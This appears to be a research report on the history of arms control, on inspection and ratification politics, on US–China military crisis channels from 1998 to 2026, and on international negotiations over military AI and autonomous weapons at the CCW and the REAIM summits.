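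Now suppose the sites hold more secrets, so that each ten points of detection adds 5. The inspecting state is then tempted to attack once detection passes 40 per cent. That level is too low to deter cheating, so no inspection scheme works. The agreement could still hold if satellites alone would catch 60 per cent of cheating, because neither side would then need inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman find cases where arms control succeeded and cases where it failed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in SALT I after satellites had improved. Satellites could miss the mobile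 missiles covered by the INF Treaty, so the Americans devised a factory sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspections could have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated some inspection teams.

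Security officials can exaggerate the danger of inspection. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records showing that by 1987 Soviet political leaders thought their military was resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This belief made the INF Treaty easier to accept, since inspections that embarrassed the generals would not change the balance of power.

Multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) are harder for the theory to explain. Some American agencies thought a ban could be monitored without inspectors. If they were right, the danger of inspection cannot explain why Washington never made a serious offer. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, so that danger may still have been part of the reason, but the Pentagon also badly wanted the weapon.

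### What presidents paid for ratification

Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, blames domestic politics for much of arms control's disappointing record. He argues that Kennedy gave up a comprehensive test ban because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs and thought the Senate would reject a treaty without their support. Nixon and Kissinger chose not to limit MIRVs, in his account, partly because the Chiefs would have demanded too much in return for their support. Miller is more convincing about MIRVs than about the test ban, because Khrushchev's refusal of inspections was also an obstacle to the ban. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so difficult only because inspection is dangerous. They argue that neither side will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

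*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines what presidents must concede to win hawks' support for arms control treaties. Most senators know less than the president about whether an adversary will comply. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheats, so the president's signature does little to reassure them. A hawkish president's signature is more informative, because a hawk would not sign an unsafe treaty. A dovish president therefore needs the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, and that senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement even if they know it was given in return for concessions, because the hawkish senator would have demanded more to endorse a bad treaty.

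Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Nixon, a hawk, promised the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber during the SALT I debate, and the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. But Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, so Nixon conceded little. Carter had more trouble with SALT II. Senator Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, while Carter had requested 3 per cent. Carter conceded about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

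The second pair of treaties dates from after the Cold War. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia unanimously, despite complaints that it had almost no verification. Obama's New START was similar in scale, but it passed by only 71 votes to 26, even after he committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons.

These cases show that dovish presidents make more concessions to win ratification, not that they fail more often. Republican presidents have signed more treaties with Moscow and won larger Senate majorities for them, but the two parties' success rates do not differ significantly. There are also only four cases, and international conditions differed between them. Soviet conduct worried senators more in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a senator's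 genuine doubts from a wish to deny the other party a victory.

Their formal model leaves out the Joint Chiefs, but they treat the Chiefs' support as generally necessary and not always sufficient. An anonymous Pentagon official described the Chiefs' backing for SALT II as part of a "silent bargaining process". The agreements on conduct avoided most of this bargaining because presidents could make them without Senate ratification.

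Political upheaval can also make agreement more likely, according to Vaynman. Rivals who are sure the other side will cheat usually sign nothing. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest can make them less sure, and then they may risk an agreement with strong monitoring. Friendlier states hedge against the same uncertainty by writing down what they had left informal, with lighter reporting rules. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's weakened position after the Iran–Contra scandal and the midterm elections, while American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the INF Treaty. The argument describes an average tendency, though, and upheaval defined this broadly is easy to find around almost any agreement.

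### Scientists as a source of ideas

Many of the ideas in these agreements came from outside government. Miller traces the modern theory of arms control to four books published in 1961, including one by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Schelling and Halperin presented arms control as an "enlargement of the scope of our military strategy", which made it easier for officials to consider.

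In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler calls these strategists and scientists an epistemic community, a network of experts who share specialist knowledge and a view of what governments should do with it. He argues that the Kennedy administration adopted their ideas and that Soviet experts and officials gradually absorbed them, which prepared the way for the ABM Treaty.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that Soviet scientists' contacts with Western colleagues, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, helped bring about Soviet restraint on nuclear testing and missile defences. The Soviet system gave scientists few ways to influence policy, but a scientist who reached the leader could change policy quickly. When politics opened up under Gorbachev, military and arms-industry opponents of restraint could also make their case more easily.

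Velikhov and Sagdeev's advice to Gorbachev on missile defences fits this account well. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement, and a leader can use a scientist's argument to justify a decision he has already made. Scientists also supplied some of the best arguments against agreements, as Latter and Teller, both insiders, did over muffled underground tests.

### Drivers, obstructers or executors

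The argument that officers drove arms control rests mainly on the 1972 and 1989 agreements. Naval and military staffs knew which manoeuvres were dangerous and wrote usable rules. The laboratories went further, starting joint work on warhead safety more than a year before their governments signed an agreement.

The test ban and SALT are the main evidence for the view that military officers obstructed arms control. The Joint Chiefs obtained weapons programmes that offset part of the restraint in these agreements, though they did not defeat either one. Some of their influence came before any negotiation, as when Johnson decided not to prepare a MIRV ban.

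A third possibility is that officers mostly carried out decisions that politicians had already made. The timing supports this, since the two governments had agreed to talk before the naval staffs met in 1971, and Crowe and Akhromeyev's contacts began at a summit. Gorbachev also overruled his General Staff on the SS-23, and Nixon removed General Allison from the SALT delegation.

This last reading probably explains when agreements happened, and the other two explain what they contained. Politicians usually decided whether to negotiate. Officers then improved agreements about conduct and demanded concessions in return for supporting agreements about weapons. People could support the same agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, with the ABM Treaty as its main example.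 The Chiefs' support for an agreement is therefore weak evidence that they shared Moscow's fears.

### Failures that left few records

A treaty leaves negotiating records, Senate hearings and memoirs, but if a Soviet colonel suggested talks and a superior said no, historians may never find out. Most of the open archives are American, which makes this gap in the record worse.

The resulting bias could run in either direction. The record understates how much officers wanted to cooperate if many of their approaches failed, and understates how much they obstructed if they blocked many proposals before a president saw them. Studies of ratification have a similar problem, because they cover only treaties that presidents thought worth signing.

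Coe and Vaynman reduce the bias by including failures, but the ones they include are prominent and well documented. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic weapons was also a prominent, well-documented failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that scholars blame its failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Small failed approaches between officers would probably be more useful for judging security channels, but they are the hardest to find.

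### What carries over to AI

The agreements on conduct are the more useful precedent for AI, because most of them did not require either side to count weapons or open its factories. Limits on AI systems themselves would be much harder. According to the Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), critics say that AI and cyber operations are harder to quantify and monitor than the weapons in past agreements. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is hardest to limit when its military uses look like its civilian ones and it is integrated into many other systems. Frontier AI has both problems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

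Violations of rules about conduct would also be harder to detect with AI than at sea. A captain in 1972 could see the other ship break the rules, but a failure inside a company's data centre might be invisible abroad unless someone chose to report it.

Private development is a further difference, because no defence ministry commands the leading AI companies as the navies commanded their ships. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Perry World House sees an advantage in private development as well, because commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

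Coe and Vaynman's theory partly supports that view, since inspecting a civilian firm in a country with a free press is safer than inspecting a military site in a closed one. But a frontier laboratory's most valuable secret is often the model that inspectors would want to examine. China may find inspection especially threatening because, as Lonergan notes, it sees AI as a matter of regime and party security as well as international security. Fear for the regime led Iraq to block inspectors.

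Rapid change is a separate obstacle. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) asks why states usually limit existing weapons and rarely future ones. A leading state keeps its technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge how fast they are catching up. By the time the leader finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted state that expects to lose its lead soon. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems, and data on early agreements since 1850. The short-lived American lead in MIRVs also fits the argument.

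Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) returns to the question of why states wait. Perry World House cites it on the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. Perry World House accepts that this wish, private developers and rapid change are real obstacles, but thinks people often overstate them. Armies take years to fit a new technology into their training and routines, so an agreement made now would not be obsolete within months. This argument is good for military AI but much weaker for loss of control, because a company could lose control of a model before any army had adopted it.

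## 1998 to 2026: how US–China military channels have worked in crises

The United States and China have had military channels since 1998, and on paper these look much like the ones Washington had with Moscow. The main difference is that the Chinese side usually stops answering in a crisis. In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Carla Freeman, who directs a foreign policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, and Alison McFarland trace this pattern back to 1999. They think Washington should keep negotiating such channels but stop relying on them in an emergency.

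### The channels

The oldest channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. It committed the two militaries to regular talks about safety at sea and in the air, but unlike the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, it gave captains no rules to follow. The two militaries agreed on non-binding rules in 2014.

| Channel | Start | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations | 1998 | Annual meetings and working groups on encounters at sea and in the air |
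| Presidential phone link | 1998 | Secure calls between the two leaders |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | 2000s | Annual review of the whole military relationship |
| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Secure calls between senior defence officials, with video since 2015 |
| Notification of major military activities | 2014 | Voluntary notice, partly over the telephone link |
| Rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters | 2014 | Non-binding rules for ships and aircraft that meet |
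| Joint staff dialogue | 2017 | Talks between three-star officers |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | 2020 | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis |
| Theatre commanders' calls | 2024 (first call) | Contact between the officers who command forces in the region |

The defence telephone link is the closest thing the two countries have to a military hotline. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and China agreed in February 2008. The two sides later added an annex on crisis notification, whose text the USC US-China Institute reproduces. The annex calls for them to review the previous year's calls at the annual policy talks and to discuss the circumstances of "all proposed calls", presumably including any that one side declined. These reviews are a sensible way to learn from failures, but they depend on the policy talks taking place.

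The joint staff dialogue shows how personnel changes can disrupt a channel. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2017), General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Fang Fenghui, the chief of China's joint staff, signed the agreement in August 2017 and planned a first meeting for November. By the time President Trump visited Beijing that November, Li Zuocheng had replaced Fang.

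Calls between theatre commanders started late, but they could be more useful than calls with China's defence minister, whose job is largely ceremonial. Theatre commanders direct the ships and aircraft that might collide.

### From Belgrade to the "October surprise"

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The presidential phone link was a year old, but Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. China also suspended military contacts.

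On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese J-8 fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained them. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific. Few Americans were better placed to reach someone in authority, but the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer his call. The maritime agreement was little help because it provided for meetings rather than emergency calls.

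The defence telephone link existed by 2016 but apparently played no part when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone that year. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back but ignored the request.

The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a military crisis as an "October surprise" before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit to Track 2 contacts, who had told the Pentagon about these fears. The public did not learn about the call until the following year. The record as a whole may be incomplete in the same way, because American officials complain openly when China refuses a call but may keep a successful one secret.

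### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach his Chinese counterpart. On 5 August China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the policy talks and the maritime consultations. The cancellations did not include the telephone link, but the policy talks were where the two sides were supposed to discuss unanswered calls.

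On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the telephone link, and Wei refused. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had thought the two sides set up the link for exactly this kind of event. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that American generals were still trying to open more lines but "the PLA is not answering that call", according to Fortune (2023). (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

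This refusal was deliberate, and the ministry gave a political reason for it, whereas the 12-hour wait in 2001 could have been the result of confusion. After Li Shangfu succeeded Wei, China gave a different reason. The United States had imposed sanctions on Li over his earlier role in buying weapons, and China said he would not speak to Austin while they remained in place. At a conference in Singapore in 2023, the two men only shook hands.

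### Restoration and two more refusals

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to resume military talks. The two countries' top officers spoke first, followed by defence policy officials in January 2024 and the maritime consultations in April. Austin then spoke to China's new defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, on 16 April. A Pentagon official said the Chinese were "not asking us for anything in return" (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*), so the summit itself seems to have been enough for China to resume the talks.

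After Pelosi's visit, Chinese interceptions became more aggressive, and one Chinese jet flew within feet of an American bomber. American officials say this behaviour towards their forces stopped after the 2023 summit, although Chinese ships went on harassing Philippine vessels. The 2014 rules for air and sea encounters were in force throughout these years, so the change in the pilots' behaviour almost certainly came from orders given higher up. In this respect the 2014 rules differ from the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which a complaint between navies could be enough to change behaviour.

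On 17 July 2024 China suspended a different set of talks, on nuclear arms control. Diplomats from the two countries had met for these talks in Washington in November 2023. The Chinese foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round, because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. China probably lost little by suspending the talks. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, argues that China cares more about building nuclear forces that could retaliate, and about keeping them secret, than about reassuring the United States.

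The military channels stayed open this time. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US Indo-Pacific Command, and General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea, held the first call between theatre commanders. China could evidently punish Washington in one channel while still using another.

But in November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that China again cited arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had previously given sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as reasons not to talk. Only days earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but their agreement on AI did not protect a routine meeting between defence ministers from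 the dispute over Taiwan.

### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

Relations improved under the second Trump administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. Two days later he announced that the two countries would set up military-to-military channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual, which seems fair because so many channels already existed. The Chinese account, quoted by Space War, referred more generally to using policy-level dialogue to "enhance trust and dispel uncertainty". The 19th round of policy talks followed in Washington on 15 and 16 December.

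In May 2026 Hegseth travelled to Beijing with Trump. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What does Pentagon chief Hegseth's presence in China say*, describe him as the first American defence chief in decades to accompany a president on a state visit there. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expected his presence to help advance crisis management. Zhou Bo, writing for Tsinghua CISS, thought Trump's trip explained why Hegseth sounded much warmer in Singapore soon afterwards than he had a year earlier. If the change in tone depends on Trump's mood, it could reverse just as quickly.

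Robson (2026) reports that Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said at the Chinese embassy in July that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years". In his own speech there, the ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement but listed four red lines, starting with Taiwan. At their September summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

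The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It was only the group's fourth meeting since 2020, although Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) calls it annual. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Both are middle-ranking officials, who can prepare an agreement but could not settle a crisis.

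On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing work on the memorandum. If so, the US is also a source of delay. The two sides reportedly hoped for a deal before a summit in Shenzhen later that month, but neither mentioned a signing in its public accounts of November's military meetings.

Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for the maritime consultations. They reviewed how each side had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

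Stephen Orlins, the president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, told a forum in Hainan by video on 6 November that Hegseth and Paparo might also visit China soon. Sputnik notes that Paparo would be the first head of the American Pacific command to visit since 2015. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, asked about the reports a week later, did not confirm them and said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)).

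The official accounts of these military talks do not mention AI. They include the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), both sides' accounts of the working group in November 2026, and the Chinese account of the Shanghai talks. China's list of results from the September summit puts the new channel for AI incidents under the AI dialogue and the military memorandum in a separate paragraph at the end. The readouts are only a few sentences long, so officers may have discussed AI without it being reported. But if AI had been a main subject, at least one side would probably have mentioned it, because both governments were already publicizing their AI dialogue.

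### Reward or safety device

American officials want channels most when relations are bad, and describe them as "guardrails" that keep a dispute from escalating. On this view, it makes no sense to cut off contact because the other side has behaved badly. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* objected in 2022 that one more hotline would give false hope of resolving disputes faster in a crisis.

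Beijing sees good communication as a result of good relations. Chinese officials think instability comes from Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests", above all Taiwan. They see talk of hotlines as a distraction, and worry that a channel that makes American patrols near China safer could also make them more frequent. Freeman and McFarland's title refers to this worry with the image of a seatbelt that encourages a speeding driver. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman made the same objection in 2021, saying Washington should not ask for a hotline while "boosting its military presence" in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Christian Science Monitor reported that unnamed Chinese sources said something similar after the balloon crisis.

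The history of negotiations fits this account. Talks that led to the presidential phone link began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. The two sides agreed on the defence telephone link after a tense year in which China tested an anti-satellite missile and turned American warships away from Hong Kong. They set up the crisis working group in 2020, when relations were also poor. Negotiating a channel helps China repair relations after a crisis, and suspending it lets China show displeasure in the next one. China benefits in both cases even if the channel is never used to communicate.

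### Why Chinese officers do not answer

Freeman and McFarland also give an explanation that is less about policy. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows downwards, and officials below the top have little authority to make decisions. A junior officer who spoke directly to Americans could face charges of foreign influence. So nobody wants to talk until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and government and decided on a response, which can take days. The American Foreign Policy Council makes the stronger claim that nobody will ever answer without the Communist Party's authorisation.

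Michael Swaine reaches a similar conclusion in *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a Quincy Institute manual for American officials, current as of August 2026. It draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and US Pacific Command paid for the project, and the Chinese partner was a foundation connected with the PLA. Swaine adds that China's military and civilian agencies have separate intelligence and decision systems, and that subordinates avoid reporting bad news to their superiors. He also says Xi's purges have made officials more reluctant to be publicly identified with a compromise. He advises Americans not to treat an unanswered call as a hostile act.

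That advice suits 2001 better than 2023, when the defence ministry explained its refusal. Hierarchy alone also doesn't easily explain the 2020 call, which a Chinese general took under the same hierarchy. Freeman and McFarland point out that in 2020 China feared an American attack and wanted to know what Washington intended. In 2023 the balloon was China's own, and talking would mostly have embarrassed Beijing. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick reassuring call could waste such an opportunity.

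China's differing treatment of its neighbours also suggests that politics, as well as hierarchy, affects its use of hotlines. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, Beijing has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines but has agreed to set one up between Vietnam's navy and the Southern Theatre Command. That agreement does not guarantee that anyone will answer the phone.

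Not all Chinese experts defend the silence. In conversations with them in 2021, the Carnegie Endowment found two schools of thought, one of which saw value in military exchanges with the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University gives a more sympathetic reason for Chinese caution. He argues that the Soviet Union was roughly the military equal of the United States but China is not, and that the weaker side cannot safely be as open. If he is right, the channels should work better as Chinese forces grow stronger. Contacts did improve in 2026, but Trump's friendlier policy is a simpler explanation than China's growing strength.

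This record suggests that China would be more willing to hear an American warning about an accident involving AI than to give one. China's hierarchy would also be a serious problem if a machine were acting faster than officials could consult each other. Swaine warns that AI can "excessively compress decision times" in a crisis. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Freeman's criticism as a reason to doubt a Chinese scholar's proposal for a military AI hotline.

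Some of the remedies Freeman and McFarland propose are meant to work around the hierarchy. They want a non-partisan coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when a new president takes office. They also recommend low-profile official meetings like those of the 1950s. Those meetings may have been little more than the two sides shouting at each other, but they continued while Washington and Beijing did not recognise each other and Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons.

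Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, proposes a text-only hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm receipt without speaking to an American or committing the leadership to anything. The pre-agreed message formats of the American and Soviet risk reduction centres served a similar purpose.

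## 2014 to 2026: military AI at the REAIM summits and the United Nations

The United States and China also discuss military AI in larger forums, which other governments usually organise. None of these forums has produced a binding rule. Since 2014 the parties to a conventional arms treaty have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that select their own targets. In 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the UN General Assembly began passing resolutions on the subject.

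### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate, which led to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then replaced these meetings. At the 2021 review conference, the United States, Japan and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021).

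In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft and revised it between sessions.

The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Much of it restates the existing laws of war. It prohibits, for example, using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The more practical part concerns "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by:

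- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command;
- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

The definition took years to settle, and delegates were still working on it on the last day of the final session, in September 2026. In den Bosch explained his interpretation in remarks that the United Nations has published as an automatic transcript. In his reading, a weapon counts if it can select and attack targets, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation chosen by officers apparently falls outside the definition. A drone that an operator sends to find and destroy any tank in an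 area falls within it, because the drone selects which tanks to hit.

### What the September 2026 session removed

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

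谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post investigation into those changes. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states consider ethics when using them, and that a human review targets identified by AI before a strike. The meeting was closed to civil society observers, and the UN cameras were off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. 谭 writes for Xinhua, a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in this story, but other delegations' public statements support much of it. Panama, for instance, regretted losing the passages on ethics and on how to apply human control in practice.

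Predictability mattered because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack will spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued in August that the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability helped to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks (ICRC (2026)). France also said that the final report left out limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

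The American delegate's explanation was milder: the group had run out of time on several topics. But 谭 also reports that the deleted passages resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration had issued in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the update by late September. American negotiators may have wanted to avoid endorsing abroad rules that their own department was about to change.

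### Why consensus is hard

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose its form. Because it sees no need for new restrictions and sees advantages in these weapons, which it says can reduce harm in war, it loses nothing if the talks fail.

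Others have narrower objections. Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. India worries about stigmatising new technology, and the United States wants more expert work before anyone settles the details.

Support for a treaty has still grown. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged even the weakened report a good enough starting point for negotiations.

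China's position is less clear. In 2018 it gave the group a paper that defined the weapons very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026 the Chinese delegate spoke for less than a minute. He supported developing rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether China wanted to negotiate a treaty.

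In November 2024 the parties to the CCW had to hold their annual meeting informally, because Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). By late 2025 it was hard to find anyone willing to chair the next review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

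### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed in closed negotiations.

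| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

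The delegates adopted the final version shortly before five in the morning. Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), and the parties have not decided whether the result will be binding.

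Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Stanciuc names Russia as the state that blocked negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says both weakened the text during the week but attributes the last objections to Russia alone. Under the consensus rule, a single state can block agreement, so once Russia refused, the United States did not have to show whether it would have done the same.

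Several countries still want to keep the talks in this forum. South Africa warned in September against moving them elsewhere, and Japan, South Korea and India all stressed that the major military powers take part in it. A treaty drafted without the United States, Russia and China could go much further, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. However, In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

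### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits don't require consensus, so no single government can block a text. The hosts prepare it, and each government decides whether to endorse it. The summits also cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis and logistics, while the Geneva talks deal only with weapons.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing at the time | United States | China |
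|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague and did not invite Russia. The summit's Call to Action asks governments to use military AI in line with international law and to keep humans responsible for decisions. It also invites them to write national strategies and keep talking with companies and researchers. These commitments were modest enough for both the United States and China to accept. Israel attended but did not endorse the document.

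More than 90 countries sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul. Its Blueprint for Action is more specific than the first summit's document and calls for legal reviews, testing, and safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences. It also addresses the danger that AI could help states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction, and it calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. About 30 of the countries that attended, including China, did not endorse it.

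China did not explain its refusal in enough detail to establish the reason. It may have objected to the nuclear passage, although Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons only two months later, when he met Biden in Lima. The Seoul wording is broader, because "informing" a decision could include early-warning systems and intelligence analysis, and China may have disliked the implication that others could ask about them. The sponsors may also have mattered. All five countries that hosted or co-hosted the summit had close ties to Washington, and China has generally said that rules on military AI should come from the United Nations.

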